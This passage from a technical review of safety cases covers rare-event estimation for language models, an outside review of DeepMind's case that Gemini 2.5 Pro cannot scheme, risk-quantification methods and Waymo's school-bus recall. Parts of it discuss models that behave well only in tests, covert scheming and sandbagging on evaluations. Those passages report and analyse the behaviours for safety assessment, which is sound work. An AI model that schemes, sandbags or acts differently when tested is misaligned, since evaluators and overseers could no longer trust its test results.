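With 65,536 runs, this produces about 4.3 billion artificial records, enough to include events that never occurred in the real runs. The estimate is reliable only if a and b are independent. Wu and Hilton choose them to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that any remaining dependence can bias the result. Suppose the target token needs large values of both a and b, and each is large on one input in 1,000. Recombining them gives a probability of one in a million. The true probability could be anywhere from zero, if they are never large together, to one in 1,000, if they are always large on the same inputs. Both extremes are possible even when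 a and b are uncorrelated overall, because other inputs can offset the correlation that these inputs create.

Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates overall. Recombination came next, and fitting a bell curve to the target token's score was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The comparison penalised an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as heavily as one ten times too high. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton corrected the estimates with a formula fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. For a dangerous behaviour, a developer usually has no known probabilities to fit such a formula to and would have to use the raw estimates, which could be considerably worse.

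These experiments are still far from a real safety case. They involve a single output token and inputs whose tokens are drawn independently, whereas a harmful agent might carry out a long plan in response to what it finds. Wu and Hilton suggest that another model could reduce longer outputs to a yes-or-no event by judging them.

They also describe how such methods might deal with a model that behaves well only in tests. The tester would define a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output. The tester would not have to guess which clue the model uses to recognise real use. However, the definition of a catastrophic output would have to exclude anything the model could do by accident.

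### A safety case about scheming

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's intentions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents an outside review of that safety case.

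According to the reviewers, DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it were as good as the best humans at avoiding detection and also had situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and how people are using it. The tests indicate that the model lacks at least one of these, so the argument doesn't have to establish that the model's aims are good. DeepMind described the model as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. It acknowledged several important defeaters but expected the case to hold for the near future, including for immediate successors within four months.

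Six people carried out the review, each spending about a day a week on it for three months. They were from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London. They used Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

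The reviewers found no quantitative target for reducing the risk and no estimate of the risk remaining after the safeguards. DeepMind had not resolved the defeaters it listed, quantified the risk they posed, or explained why that risk was acceptable. The case did not define severe harm. It also did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The tests covered only the language model, although its tools, stored memory and access permissions also affect what it can do.

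These omissions make it impossible to tell whether the evidence was strong enough. An assessor who is 95% confident in the inability claim, and assumes the worst if it is false, estimates a 5% chance of severe harm. Whether that is acceptable depends on a risk target and the other safeguards.

The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model would need some situational awareness to do this, so the results are most likely to be misleading when the model has the ability the tests are meant to detect. The reviewers judged the results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on these tasks, and weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use.

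The reviewers used two accidents to challenge the premise that a model must avoid detection to cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither required concealment. The CrowdStrike failure is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The failure shows that ordinary oversight can miss a disastrous change, though not that a scheming model could succeed without stealth. It is still relevant because the main claim in DeepMind's diagram covers all severe harm, including accidents.

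The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research, and they applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision. They did not quantify the evidence themselves, because the necessary probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. Asking DeepMind for a residual-risk figure is reasonable, but these problems suggest that nobody could have calculated a reliable one from these tests.

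### Proposals for stating the remaining risk

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want developers to manage residual risk from the start of development. In their view, too many safety cases for advanced models rely on tests of the finished product. Their example is a model that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

1. Identify the source of the hazard. The training data contain relevant knowledge, and there are too many data to remove all of it.
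2. Reduce the risk by training the model on people's ratings of its answers. This is imperfect, so some harmful requests will still succeed.
3. Reduce what remains by training the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
4. Have a named risk owner decide whether to accept the rest or spend more on reducing it. The owner must also consider side effects, such as a model that flatters users because they rate flattery highly.

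The procedure records who accepted which risk and why, a record that the DeepMind case lacked, but it does not give a probability. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced measured scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. Those percentages come from tests, so they may differ greatly from the rate in actual use.

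Feakins and colleagues also discuss harms whose severity seems infinite, which would make even the smallest probability unacceptable. They suggest the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle instead, but the risk owner can apply it only with an estimate of how much risk another safeguard would remove.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to produce such estimates. They choose representative scenarios, break each into steps, estimate the risk without AI, select tests of AI ability that relate to the steps, ask experts how much AI would change each estimate, and combine the answers. For a cyberattack, the calculation is

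expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(all steps succeed) × damage per success.

In an invented example, 50 groups each attempt four attacks a year. An attack has three steps, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and causes $5 million in damage if all three succeed. The expected damage is 50 × 4 × 0.03 × $5 million, or $30 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success probability of the second step, the expected damage rises to $120 million a year.

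The experts consider a model that can solve test problems up to a certain difficulty, and estimate the probability that a step would succeed with its help. They give a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range, then discuss their answers and revise them. A computer repeatedly draws values from the resulting distributions to estimate a range for the total damage. Because suitable experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five experts. The trend in its estimates closely matched that of one of two human groups, but it tended to give higher estimates of how much AI would help attackers.

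As a check, a cybersecurity expert reviewed twelve probabilities, three of which had been secretly falsified, and objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one person, and his ability to spot implausible figures doesn't show that the other nine were accurate.

The method is weakest on undiscovered risks. Standard models of this kind can include an allowance for unmodelled routes to harm, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. They also acknowledge that their ranges describe uncertainty about average values, so the total is probably too low if rare events cause most of the damage. They estimate the number of attackers and their chance of success separately, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers.

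Ziosi and colleagues list unsettled questions without proposing solutions. Developers mostly set limits on what a model can do, which do not translate directly into a probability of harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires a safety margin for problems such as incomplete testing and safeguards that users get around, but developers often omit it. It is also unclear how to add up risks as different as cyberattacks and discrimination, or whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model.

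They question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so quickly, since a structured argument about known hazards may create false confidence about unknown ones. Feakins and colleagues would reply that a safety case should develop along with the system. That would help with hazards found during development, but the developer would still need an allowance for the rest.

Many developers estimate marginal risk instead of stating the total risk. Marginal risk is the risk a new model adds to a baseline, such as the developer's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed as the baseline moves. If each new model adds 10% to the risk of the one before, every release may look acceptable, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high.

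## How retraining and field experience change the estimate

A failure probability applies only to one set of weights and one operational profile. Retraining changes which inputs the network gets wrong, and a new season or a new line changes how often each input occurs. Either change can make a previously correct estimate wrong.

### New weights

Suppose a detector misses grey tarpaulins at dusk, which make up 0.0002 of demands. The developer retrains the network on pictures of tarpaulins until it detects them. The network uses the same weights for every image, so retraining also changes its outputs for people, branches and boulders. If the network now misses a kind of fallen branch that makes up 0.0003 of demands, retraining has made the detector worse.

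Test results and any proofs from before retraining apply to the old network, so the developer has to repeat both for the new one. The old test images are still useful if the developer kept them out of the retraining, and a computer can rerun 100,000 of them in under three hours at a tenth of a second each. They become less useful with repeated use, because a developer who keeps retraining until the network passes a particular set is partly fitting the network to that set.

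Recordings from a self-driving car are harder to reuse. If the new software brakes where the old software drove on, the rest of the recording shows a situation that would no longer arise, and the developer has to simulate what would have happened instead.

### A drifting profile

The operational profile can also drift while the weights stay the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of a car that drives in one city all year. The streets don't change, but the proportions of rain, darkness and glare differ between summer and winter.

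A railway can look for drift by counting how often each kind of demand occurs. Fifty freight trains that each meet two demands a day will together meet about 3,000 a month. If the share in snow rose from 1% to 3%, the monthly count would rise from about 30 to 90, which would be easy to notice. Drift in a rare kind of obstacle is harder to detect this way. If its share rose from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, the railway would still expect only about one every three months. If the network always missed that obstacle, the change would add 0.00009 to the failure probability, which is 75 times the limit for a network working alone.

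### A fault that arrived with an update

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. In 2025 some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a notice it had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator.

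The software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in a bus's way, and moved the car. According to the filing, this behaviour appeared only with that release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. It is not clear from the filing whether the change involved retraining a network, but an update to one function caused failures in another that had not changed, as one would expect from retraining.

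NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about two million a week. If Waymo's account is right, none of those first 100 million miles could have revealed the fault, because the cars' software at the time did not have it.

Waymo's own monitoring found the first known event, which happened on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report about a car that had driven around a bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. When it filed the recall on 10 December, it knew of no collisions and 12 police citations related to the fault.

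From mid-September to mid-November the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles and received about one citation per 1.5 million miles. That rate is low partly because most of those miles had no school bus in them. If a car meets a stopped bus once every 10,000 miles, an invented figure, the fleet met about 1,800 and received a citation at one in 150 of them. The true failure rate would be higher, because a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it.

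The fault could therefore recur for two months without noticeably worsening Waymo's overall safety record. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when the company announced the recall, it also said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Passing a school bus seldom causes a crash, so the fault would hardly affect crash statistics even if the cars passed every bus they met. An operator has to count violations and near misses separately from crashes, and divide them by the number of times they could have happened.

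### Whether the fix worked

The violations continued. In a letter to Waymo, the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. By late January 2026 the district had counted 23 (Education Week, 2026).

One of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November fix may have completely removed the fault it was written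 for, but it could not prevent this failure. An assessor who removes a hazard from the estimate because engineers have repaired one cause is assuming that the hazard has no other causes.

NHTSA opened a formal inquiry into the fix on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. It covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA said that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. This shows that the hazard remained, but the fix may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix lasted nearly a year. If violations had fallen from ten a month to two, most of them would still have come after the fix.

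Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. To judge this record, an assessor would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars have met since then. By the rule of three, 300 encounters without a violation support a failure probability of at most 1%, and 3,000 support 0.1%. The period includes the summer holidays, and the districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school. If the company agreed, citations would fall even with unchanged software.

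Reducing exposure is often quicker than repairing software. Waymo had no final remedy ready in two other recalls in 2026. According to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits in one after finding that cars might drive into floodwater, and restricted freeway driving in the other because cars might enter closed construction zones. Both measures change the operational profile but leave the faults in place.

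### Carrying evidence across a change

Discarding all earlier evidence after every change is wasteful, and keeping all of it is unsafe. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to find a middle way. Their 2026 paper keeps the software fixed and changes only the season. In their example, the assessor wants to claim that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000, and starts with three beliefs:

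- There is an 80% chance that the winter failure probability is at most one in 10,000.
- There is an 80% chance that the summer failure probability is at most one in 10,000.
- There is a 90% chance that summer is no worse than winter.

The third belief is based on a fall in the share of difficult scenarios from 14% to 9%, though turning that fall into "90%" requires judgement. The car then handles 200 summer scenarios without failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that the worst-case confidence in the claim is 84.4% with no winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They conclude that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

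These percentages are too high to be the worst case. The following prior satisfies all three beliefs:

| Probability | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | one in 10,000 | one in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0 | just above one in 1,000 |
| 10% | just above one in 1,000 | the same as in winter |
| 10% | 1 | one in 10,000 |

With this prior, the confidence is 82.7% without winter evidence and 84.7% with it. The main conclusion survives, since by this calculation 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones. But the paper also reports that the benefit of more winter evidence levels off, and with this prior it eventually reverses:

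| Clean winter scenarios | Confidence after 200 clean summer scenarios |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82.7% |
| 1,000 | 84.7% |
| 2,200 | 85.8% |
| 10,000 | 75.5% |
| 50,000 | 5.3% |

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) had already explained this effect in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. A very long clean record is evidence that the old situation was almost perfectly safe. The assessor has left a 10% chance that the change made things worse, and the three beliefs allow that 10% to consist of exactly the cases in which the old situation was perfectly safe. Those cases get more weight as the old record improves.

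Their remedy is a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must have confidence φ that the new situation is no worse than the old one, whatever the old failure probability was. As the old record grows, the worst-case confidence approaches the value from the basic conservative formula for the new tests alone, with φ replacing the prior confidence that the system meets the stricter limit. If φ is 90% and the other numbers stay the same, about 830 new tests are enough for 95% confidence. The assessor would need about 1,730 without the old record, and about 3,000 by the rule of three.

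The assumption suits some changes much better than others. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can only trigger the safe action. The new system then fails only on demands where the old system would also have failed. The assessor still has to allow for design mistakes, such as a monitor that rejects correct detections.

Retraining gives no such guarantee, because it can create failures on inputs that the old network handled correctly. The assumption is least believable when the old network was very good, because retraining could then make it much worse but only slightly better. An assessor could base φ on the developer's history of updates. To claim with 95% confidence that at most one update in 100 makes the network less safe, the developer would need 299 earlier updates, none of which reduced safety. At one update every two weeks,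 that would take eleven and a half years, and someone would have to measure how each update affected safety.

### Letting a small fleet earn a larger one

Any assessment made before operation may be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. Safe operation under strict monitoring gradually reduces doubt about the assessment (Strigini, 2025).

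*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this into a method for planning a fleet. The assessor chooses a required confidence, say 95%, that no mishap will occur during further operation. The method then gives how much further operation the record so far can justify, as a multiple k of the operation completed without a mishap.

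The multiple depends on P, the prior probability that the system has no relevant fault at all. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived this long. The confidence that the next k times as much operation will also be free of mishaps is

[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x],

and the assessor takes the lowest value over all x. If P is 92% and k is 5, the lowest value is just over 95%, at an x of about 0.7. A fleet that has run for 100 vehicle-months without a mishap has therefore earned 500 more. If P is only 50%, it has earned 20.

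In one of their examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years in a restricted place such as a mine, then adds ten vehicles a month. The table follows that plan with k = 5, assuming no mishaps. The fourth column shows the estimate from the rule of three, which ignores the prior.

| Month | Vehicles | Vehicle-months so far | Upper limit on mishaps per vehicle-month | Further vehicle-months earned | How long they last |
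|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 0.05 | 300 | 18 months |
| 24 | 5 | 120 | 0.025 | 600 | 10 months |
| 36 | 125 | 900 | 0.0033 | 4,500 | 20 months |
| 60 | 365 | 6,780 | 0.0004 | 33,900 | 54 months |

The margin is smallest around month 24, when a growing fleet starts to use up what five vehicles have built up. Bishop and colleagues calculate that adding only three vehicles a month for the first year would keep the margin above 15 months. If the company instead put 1,000 vehicles into service at month 24, they would use up the 600 vehicle-months in 18 days.

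The method depends heavily on P, and a 92% chance of no relevant fault is hard to believe for a trained network. Bishop and colleagues do not expect such confidence in a car for public roads. For an early period, they treat a very low accident rate as zero. At one accident per 100 million kilometres, this approximation leaves out at most a 1% chance of an accident per million kilometres driven. An assessor who is 80% confident in that rate and requires 90% confidence in accident-free operation gets a k of about 3 before allowing for this error.

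Updates are harder to accommodate because the vehicle-months were recorded with the old weights. A company that retrains at month 36 and updates all 125 vehicles at once has a large fleet running weights with no field record. It can install the new weights on a few vehicles first, but a small trial may miss a fault like Waymo's. If 5% of Waymo's fleet had run the August release for four weeks, it would have driven about 400,000 miles. At one citation per 1.5 million miles, there was a 77% chance of seeing none in that distance. A trial during the school holidays would have encountered hardly any school buses.

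### Approval followed by monitoring

Regulators face the same difficulty, because they cannot fully examine a driving system before it goes on the road. Regulation 2022/1426 is the EU's first framework for approving types of automated vehicle. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) identifies three ways it differs from ordinary vehicle approval. The regulation limits where and when the system may drive, tests the whole vehicle's behaviour in scenarios instead of examining its parts, and relies more on road tests and on surveillance after the vehicle reaches the market.

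Eriksson argues that the last of these removes the boundary between testing and use. In his view, the public become subjects in a "continuously extended laboratory", and the approval process leaves the rules and the technology to be adjusted later without ever resolving the uncertainty.

Britain's draft Statement of Safety Principles is meant to guide both the authorisation and the monitoring of automated vehicles. Its topics include obeying traffic rules, responding to hazards and protecting vulnerable road users. The transport-technology association ITS UK supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Without a metric, monitoring can record many incidents without any agreement on when the operator has to stop.

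NHTSA wants to rely more on tests. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), it plans to define "behavioral competencies" with measurable tests, so that a manufacturer can know for certain whether a vehicle complies. A test with a stopped school bus would be an obvious candidate. Such tests would have to be repeated for every release and would cover only hazards that somebody had already thought of.

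The reply to Eriksson is that some uncertainty will remain after any amount of testing, and staged deployment keeps the early harm small. Bishop and colleagues call incremental deployment "the only sure way of building up, gradually, evidence of sufficient safety". Suppose a vehicle is much worse than its developer believes and has a mishap every 100 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would have about one mishap in two years, while 1,000 would have ten a month.

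The protection is weaker against rarer faults. With one mishap in 10,000 vehicle-months, the five vehicles have only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem in two years, and the public would discover it after the fleet had grown. Staging also does not resolve Eriksson's objection about consent, because even a small trial exposes people who have not agreed to take part. In one of the Austin incidents, for example, a car stopped briefly for the bus and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.
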